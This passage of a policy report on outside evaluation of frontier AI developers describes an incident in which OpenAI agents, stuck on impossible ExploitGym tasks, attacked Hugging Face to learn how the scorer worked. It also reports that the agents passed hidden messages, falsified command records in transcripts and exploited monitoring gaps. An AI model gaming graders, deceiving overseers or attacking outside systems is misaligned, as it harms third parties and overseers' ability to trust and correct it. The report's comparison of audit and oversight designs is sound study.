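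These events also partly test METR's conclusions from May. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, but hundreds of them worked together for days on a project no human had approved. When OpenAI investigated a security alert on 19 July, it linked its agents to the attack within a day and began shutting the test down. This fits METR's view that agents could start something but not withstand an active investigation. However, OpenAI's staff had also investigated suspicious activity in late June and early July and then let the tests resume, so METR's reassurance depends on investigators recognising what they have found.

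### Where the two accounts differ

The two reports agree that an unreleased research model drove most of the attack and that agents stuck on impossible tasks were most likely to look for ways to cheat. They differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and described the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look honestly earned.

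*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter public account, gives both explanations. It names the search for solutions as a primary driver, but acknowledges that many agents kept attacking after they had the answer because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got it. So the independent explanation is probably closer to the truth. It is also more worrying, because a company can keep answers out of agents' reach more easily than it can stop agents from trying to deceive whoever judges them.

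The accounts also seem to conflict over whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which an agent caused a command or its result to be recorded falsely. All of these were small, obvious tests of the technique. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an entry after the system recorded it. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent did this, or it may have meant a different set of logs. Readers cannot tell which, because the transcripts are not public. The answer matters because OpenAI plans to prevent future attacks by monitoring such records more closely.

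OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of events. The investigators had no permission to check this, because the agreed terms excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's report gives some reason to think it was, since agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May. One internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these facts even though they make it look worse.

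OpenAI also claimed that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software of its coding product cut agents' tendency to break into other systems by more than 99 percent. But OpenAI designed these experiments after the incident and ran them itself. Wijk and colleagues thought the company's cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the terms of their work also excluded safeguards.

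Where the two reports agree, they support each other less than two separate inquiries would, because the investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. OpenAI also read and commented on several of the investigators' drafts before publishing its own report, which the investigators had not seen beforehand. The reports' disagreements over motive and records are better evidence that the investigators had reached their own view.

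### What the investigators may have missed

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so Wijk and colleagues could not read the evidence themselves. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents used about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI.

These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, and the later search that found them overlooked at least one case. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them.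 Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a rival, unless the team ran a freely available model on OpenAI's own computers.

The investigators also had limited time. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts but had no time to read much of the resulting analysis on three subjects, including how agents had tried to avoid security checks. They discovered the falsified records only on the third visit, and would have missed them if they had stopped after the planned two days.

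A faulty test can also cause harm directly. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and gave some agents far more reasoning time than customers get. Both choices were sensible ways to find out what a model can do, but they made the test more dangerous. An outside evaluator running such a test would need the same secure facilities as the developer.

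### Government testers

Governments began testing unreleased models before most of this work. In August 2024 the US institute that later became CAISI signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart, now called AISI, published results from joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

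The institutes' testers have found flaws in the companies' systems. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had discovered two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic announced that the two institutes had found ways around its safeguards, including a universal jailbreak, and that it had redesigned part of its system in response. These findings helped the companies improve their products, but the public learned of them from the companies, after the repairs.

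A government institute may have security clearances and secret knowledge about weapons that a nonprofit lacks, but a voluntary agreement does not guarantee it access, as AISI discovered with Mythos 5.1. A government can also be a party to the dispute, as the United States was over Claude Fable 5. Its testers then need some independence from the officials whose decision they may undermine.

### First findings from embedded evaluators

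An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access close to that of a senior employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, points out that testing only the finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so an ordinary pre-release test would not have included it. Apollo has an interest here, because it wants to become an embedded evaluator and offers its own monitoring product, but its argument is sound.

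METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows both the value and the limits of testing before release. Sol cheated often during the test, which was a useful warning about one of the models in the attack. But METR could not have learned from the test that OpenAI was running thousands of agents where they could find one another.

METR and Redwood tried a form of embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI computers never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring system that could have let agents act unobserved. OpenAI said it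 had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

In another study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates and interviews with staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes the study as separate from the company's plans for embedded evaluators, though it also relied on deep access. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

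McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Ajeya Cotra, who works on other projects at METR, read the study and Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stood. According to Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. If so, this is some evidence that the team was not just confirming what it already believed.

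On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Why companies limit access and publication

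Developers withhold information from evaluators partly for fear that an evaluator's staff could take secrets to a competitor, as The Straits Times mentions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces another reason, which McCandlish gave for Anthropic's many redactions in the study of its research speed. He argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the work would show others how to go faster and so increase the risk that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

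McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but also convenient for a company with valuable secrets. METR stated that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz adds that these redactions covered METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement on one of the most important steps in working out whether the trend will continue.

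OpenAI sometimes had practical reasons for refusing access. The investigators could not run the research model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and the company said its own researchers could not use it either. Other practical obstacles could be overcome. In early August, OpenAI told the investigators that collecting the complete data would take substantial extra time. They wrote in their next draft that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and within about a week OpenAI offered them a nearly complete set. OpenAI may just have finished collecting the data, but the investigators' right to describe the limits of their work publicly probably helped.

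The terms of four of these projects show how much control the developers kept.

| Project | What the evaluators saw | Developer's power over the public version | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report | Veto or redact any part | Nothing |
| Hugging Face investigation | Messages, about 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers | Redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Some technical details and all but 30 direct quotations from agents' reasoning |
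| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents and some technical staff | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | The evaluators could not independently disclose this |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed | Scores for unreleased models, estimates and staff | Redact | A lot, including some key findings |

The evaluators with the least access were the only ones who published without cuts. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but companies have more reason to redact a report by someone who has seen more of their secrets. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, the company received a 61-page report while the public got only the summary. Such a review can make a company safer, but it does little to help outsiders decide whether to believe the company.

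### When companies choose who gets in

Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, METR depends for future work on the companies it examines. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and said this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions on the questions they had agreed to answer.

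Companies sometimes keep working with evaluators that criticize them. METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research in May, and Anthropic later gave METR the August risk report and extensive data on its research speed. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR after the Hugging Face report. These examples are encouraging, but both companies were under unusual public pressure at the time, and it would be hard to notice if companies stopped inviting an evaluator back.

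Companies also decide what evaluators may ask. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an AI incident requires being able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators interviewed staff and got most of the transcripts, but they could not run the main model or study its training. They could therefore describe what the agents did much better than they could explain why OpenAI had produced models that would do it, or say whether those models might have done something worse in other circumstances.

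Nobody can use this record to estimate how often developers' safety claims are wrong, because evaluators have not examined a random sample of claims, and a company with a serious problem may be the least likely to let them in. Vetoes add to the difficulty because readers cannot tell how many critical reviews are missing. If Anthropic had blocked the October review, the public might never have known it existed. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with unpublished drug trials, and now register trials in public before they know the results. Developers and evaluators could do the same by announcing each review when it begins.

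## Auditors, standards bodies and licensed verifiers proposed for AI

In 2026, outsiders examined frontier developers on terms the developers had accepted. That year, researchers, company heads and legislators proposed other arrangements. Some researchers want a profession of AI auditors with its own overseer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body. Two members of Congress want the government to license private verifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators, and six companies have told the White House they will hire external auditors. The table compares the designs on five points.

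| Design | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | What it publishes | What follows a negative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit profession | The developer hires an accredited auditor | The developer at first, someone else for the deepest audits | From limited test access to everything in the company | A summary, while the board gets the full report | Pressure from customers, insurers and investors |
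| Industry-funded standards body | Undecided | Developers | Models, up to 30 days before release | Undecided | Possibly an industry-wide slowdown |
| Licensed verifiers | The government licenses them | Probably developers | The largest developers' models and safety plans | Developers publish risk reports, with redactions | Court action or an emergency order from the government |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Undecided, but pay must not depend on findings | Whatever senior staff doing similar work can see | Findings and evidence, with limited redactions | Nothing automatic, but the evaluator can go straight to the board |
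| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | Probably the developer | The developer's controls and monitoring | Reports to a committee of the board | The committee sees that staff fix the problem |

### Auditors and the four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge whether its systems and practices are good enough. This goes well beyond checking records against a rule and amounts to refereeing. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it never releases, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions, because testing one model can mislead if the company runs others with weaker safeguards.

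Audits differ in depth, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on a conclusion. The levels describe the auditor's confidence, not the company's merit. For example, an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The dates below are estimates from January 2026, and the costs are rough guesses.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible | Cost |
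|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the systems' inner workings, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
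| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

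A Level 1 auditor takes most of an AI company's statements on trust. It might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At Level 2 the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests and looks for signs that staff selected favourable results. At Level 3 the auditor also tracks the company's use of computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word.

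Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack fits neither level well. The investigators had transcripts, messages and staff interviews, roughly the access Level 2 calls for, but spent only six days at OpenAI, less than even a Level 1 audit normally takes.

The case for such audits rests on long practice in other fields, where companies show their secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under contracts that punish leaks. Two of the proposed rules would also have helped in the disputes of 2026. First, an audit's conclusions would lapse when the system changed significantly, as Claude Fable 5 did when Anthropic replaced its classifier. Second, an auditor refused access without a good reason could draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal,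 as financial auditors do. So far, investigators of AI incidents have only been able to describe what they did not see.

Audits can also turn into box-ticking. If insurers or government buyers require a Level 2 audit, developers have a reason to get one as cheaply as possible, and auditors have a reason to make passing easy. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to oversee financial auditors. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and inspect auditors' work, and it could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat.

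Such a body could discipline a careless auditor, but it would have no power over the developer. It would also need legislation, and until then the plan relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. That pressure is weakest where the danger is to the general public, because they are not customers.

The plan relaxes its independence rules because experts are scarce. Many people who understand frontier systems own shares in the companies that build them, so the paper would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that could carry out or sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Their employers would gain from a rule requiring audits, though these co-authors are also among the people who know best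 what an audit needs.

### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis called for an American-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, nonprofit organisation that oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines their books, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Members can appeal its decisions, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can review its penalties.

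Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). However, a developer required only to submit a model, not to pass the tests, might still release one that had done badly. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

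An industry-funded body has advantages over a government laboratory. It can pay more than the civil service, which helps it hire people who could otherwise work for the developers. It would test every company's models the same way, so outsiders could compare the results. It could also ask all developers to slow down together, whereas a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

The most obvious risk is capture by the companies that pay. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and the chief AI adviser at NIST, compare the plan to credit ratings, where borrowers paid for their own grades before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this risk by having more governors from the public than from the industry. But public members can develop conflicts of interest too, and the balance of a board can shift over time without anyone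 breaking a rule.

They see other difficulties that FINRA never had. An AI body would quickly produce national security secrets, and its access to every company's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. European and Asian governments may not accept an American body that American companies fund. The science of testing is also not settled enough for the body to certify a model with much confidence, so they would have it certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead, and call its early verdicts provisional.

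Thirty days is also too short for a Level 2 audit, though it is enough for a quick Level 1 audit. A review before release would miss models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so Nguyen and colleagues would require access to those as well.

The White House showed interest at first. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described the proposed body as an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. By September, people disagreed about how close such a body should be to the president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standard-setting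 and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. At the end of that month, the administration chose a voluntary accord with the companies. None of its four parts creates a shared standards body.

### Licensed verifiers

A licensed verifier, or independent verification organisation, is a private body that the government permits to test AI systems against a public standard. The government sets the level of safety required, and the verifier chooses how to test for it. Fathom, an advocacy group, has spent two years developing the idea, which it sets out in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom wants verifiers to examine the models with their own tools and methods, not just confirm that developers do what they say.

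Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included the idea in a federal draft in June 2026 and in a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, a month later. Some states have also taken it up.

| Measure | What it provides | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI licenses verifiers to oversee frontier models | Discussion draft, released 4 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A Commerce Department official licenses verifiers to assess the largest developers | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
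| Virginia | A formal study of licensed verification | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Connecticut | A voluntary trial in which experts check products against state safety goals | Enacted in May 2026 |
| California SB 813 | As introduced, the attorney general designates private bodies to certify developers, who gain some protection from lawsuits | Bill, introduced in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | As introduced, AI auditors enrol with a state agency | Bill, introduced in 2025 |

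The Great American AI Act was a text released for public comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Under it, a verifier that found an imminent threat would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that had opted in. Those officials could then ask a court to stop the developer or fine it. The verifier could not ban anything itself, so a developer would get a hearing before losing its product.

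The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require verification only for "very large" developers. The thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry, and it could lose the licence for misrepresentation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that developers who broke the bill's reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

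The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She also wants audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), cite a Politico report that Obernolte, the other author, has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

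Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. In late November, House Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's AI legislation before then, while they still had a majority, according to the Russian newspaper report *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel at which a Utah Republican legislator and a privacy advocate both said they did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year.

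Fathom makes a good argument for letting verifiers compete. A law that prescribed one way to test models would soon go out of date, as benchmarks do. Licensed verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed in practice.

But competition helps only if the customers want a strict test. A developer that can choose among licensed verifiers may pick the one most likely to pass it, which gives the others a reason to be lenient too. The threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent because it depends on someone finding the verifier's mistake. A lenient car inspector will sooner or later pass a car whose brakes fail, but AI catastrophes are rare even when safeguards are poor, so a lenient AI verifier could work for years without a visible failure. Fathom itself says that a competitive market is better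 suited to voluntary checks than to checks for catastrophic risks, which it thinks should be mandatory.

According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework calls for licensed evaluators and for safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones, while OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors. Anthropic would also let the government block or deter a model's release when outside assessors find an unacceptable risk, whereas OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role.

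A federal bill would require an evaluator who found an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation, according to *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, the Iranian agency Mehr News' summary of a Reuters report. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model but could not halt it alone. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and serious enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or injure more than 50 people. Anthropic said the bill highlights ideas from its framework.

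If the government had used this power in a case like Fable's, a requirement for a judge's approval would have forced officials to show their evidence to someone outside the executive branch, which they never publicly did in June. But a judge who took two weeks over a real emergency would leave the dangerous model running in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders avoid this delay by relying on the Commerce Secretary's judgment.

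### Terms for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. Neither promise settled what the evaluators could publish or what would happen if they fell out with their hosts. Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several people who run evaluation organisations, want all frontier developers to accept five conditions:

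1. Evaluators are independent. No developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without going through its managers.
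4. Developers do not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators can count on their funding even after a harsh report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, except to the private data of customers and other outsiders.

Embedding has two advantages over the other designs. It needs no new law, and OpenAI had signed up its first four organisations within about two months of Altman's promise. It also lets outsiders watch a model during development, as Apollo Research urged, rather than only in the month before release.

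METR's unpaid work inside companies during the summer would mostly have met the first condition. It would have met the third less well, since the public saw only a summary of the review of OpenAI's monitoring. The letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would limit the time a company has to make them. Anthropic could still have used the public safety exception to defend its redactions to METR's study of its research speed. A stronger condition would let someone other than the company settle such disagreements, and Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration.

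The main objection to embedded evaluators is that the company can remove them. The fourth condition forbids retaliation, but a chief executive's promise is not a contract, and even with a contract, a company could get rid of a critic by letting the agreement expire and saying that its needs had changed. As a partial remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose putting several years of funding and access into one agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. A company might still pay a penalty to end the agreement early, but its withdrawal would be public.

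Daily contact with the company's staff creates another risk. Evaluators who eat lunch with the people they assess, and may hope to join the company, can start to see problems the way its staff do. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. A waiting period is hard to require in a field with so few experts, and they would let recent employees take narrow supporting roles on an audit.

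The letter's signatories described embedded evaluation as an addition to public disclosure and wider access for independent researchers, not a replacement for them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a joint commitment. Each company would adopt internal controls, set up a team to check that the controls work, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all three. The companies can leave at any time, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as self-regulation.

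The accord could still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that if a company made these promises and broke them, regulators or private parties might sue it for deceptive practices, and a listed company might have misled its investors. Courts might also start to treat the four layers as the ordinary standard of care, even for developers that never signed. The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Through the accord, six competitors also publicly accepted that outsiders should check their controls, which no bill had achieved.

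However, its auditor clause is narrow. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides how they are intended to operate. If a developer's policy were to review one in every thousand suspicious requests, an auditor who found that staff did so would have to report that the control worked, even if attackers were getting through in the other 999.

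The timetable makes this problem worse. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some auditors may start work a month before their clients have settled those standards. The board committees should also have met by the end of January.

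Speaking to the panel that Keith reported on, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from existing standards organisations. His members would prefer light rules, but he is right that without a standard, an audit certificate gives a company's customers very little information. Commercial auditors also have a reason to want clear rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary on the accord, argues that a credible market protects auditors who work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

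### Separating the payer from the tester

All five designs need money, and most of it would probably come from the developers. Funders can most easily capture an evaluator when a single company pays it directly. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions begin to question an auditor's independence when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An evaluator that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, and charged them equally, would get almost 17 percent from each. There are so few frontier developers that even an evaluator working for all of them would exceed that threshold.

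Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so that a company could no longer punish a harsh report by cancelling the evaluator's next fee. Fathom reports that Anthropic's framework includes pooled funding. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for Level 3 audits, and they wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026.

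A $1 million audit would be a small expense for these companies. A developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's threshold would have spent an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, and the audit would cost 0.03 percent of that. Governments could pay instead. The legislation that Vedomosti describes would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, enough for about 100 Level 2 audits a year, though CAISI would use the money to develop and test safety rules and monitor the industry. The shortage is of people who can do audits, and a funding pool would not increase their number unless it also paid for training.

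If contributions to a funding pool are voluntary, a large developer can threaten to stop paying, which would hurt every evaluator at once. A legal duty to contribute would solve this. Pooling also offers little protection when all the contributors want the same answer. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues would not let industry money fund the writing of standards that define "safe" and "tested". They would direct the companies' money to shared testing tools and leave the evaluations to institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND.

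Whoever runs the pool must also decide which evaluator examines which company. If developers keep that choice, evaluators still have to please them to get work, even though the pool pays. The reformed audits in Gujarat combined a central fund with random assignment. Random assignment would be harder for AI because an evaluator may lack the right specialists for a particular model. A fund could instead appoint a qualified evaluator for a fixed term of several years and then replace it, so that neither the company nor the evaluator could influence when the work ended.

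## Whether a scientific society could do the work

None of the five designs gives the job to a learned society or a scientific panel, although such bodies once judged claims about pumps in Paris and battery salts in Washington. Academies have some appeal as referees because most of their members have secure jobs elsewhere, so they lose little if a developer dislikes their verdict, and because governments already know how to ask academies for advice. Several scientific bodies now write about AI, but they mostly summarise evidence that others have produced.

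### What scientific bodies do on AI now

The US National Academies, which include the National Academy of Sciences, publish studies by expert committees. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists their recent work on AI. In 2025 they reported on the future of work and on biotechnology, and in 2026 they produced a "rapid expert consultation" on cybersecurity, a short report that experts write much faster than a full study. Each of these covers a subject, such as how AI will change hacking, rather than one company's claims about its model. The Academy did judge a named product in the AD-X2 case, but only because the Commerce Secretary asked it to. Kearney mentions no such request about an AI model.

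Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, led 96 experts in writing the 2025 edition. Thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel, according to Bommasani's *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The experts gather and weigh existing evidence but do not test models. Because much AI research has not been peer reviewed, they have to judge the quality of each source. Reviewers of drafts have included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which helps to catch mistakes but would be awkward if the experts ruled on those companies' claims.

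The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries (Shein, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, 2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The panel's task is to document where scientists agree and disagree, without telling governments what to do (*Preliminary Report*, 2026). United Nations University (2025) describes this kind of body as the most common one in the UN system and says its purpose is to synthesise evidence for policymakers.

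In September 2026 the UN panel came closer to refereeing with *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that examined an incident at a named company, the Hugging Face attack. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

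OpenAI had called the attack an "outlier scenario". Bengio said in the press release that it was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals". His statement conflicts with the impression OpenAI gave but does not quite contradict its claim, because OpenAI was describing a rare combination of events and Bengio was describing how the agents behaved. The panel also had no way to settle the matter, because it relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and other research, and OpenAI's terms had stopped the investigators from asking whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

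There is no public record of any of these bodies ruling on a named developer's claim about its model's capabilities or safety. The UN panel's brief comes closest to such a ruling.

The panel has one protection that METR lacked in its work for OpenAI and Anthropic. It can publish its findings without anyone's approval. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had suggested letting a council of 40 governments change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds vote, to win political support, but the panel's findings are not subject to UN review. However, the panel covers only non-military uses of AI, which could make it hard for the panel to judge a claim about weapons. It also has no right to enter a company. When Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief, he could only encourage experts from AI developers and safety institutes to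 engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

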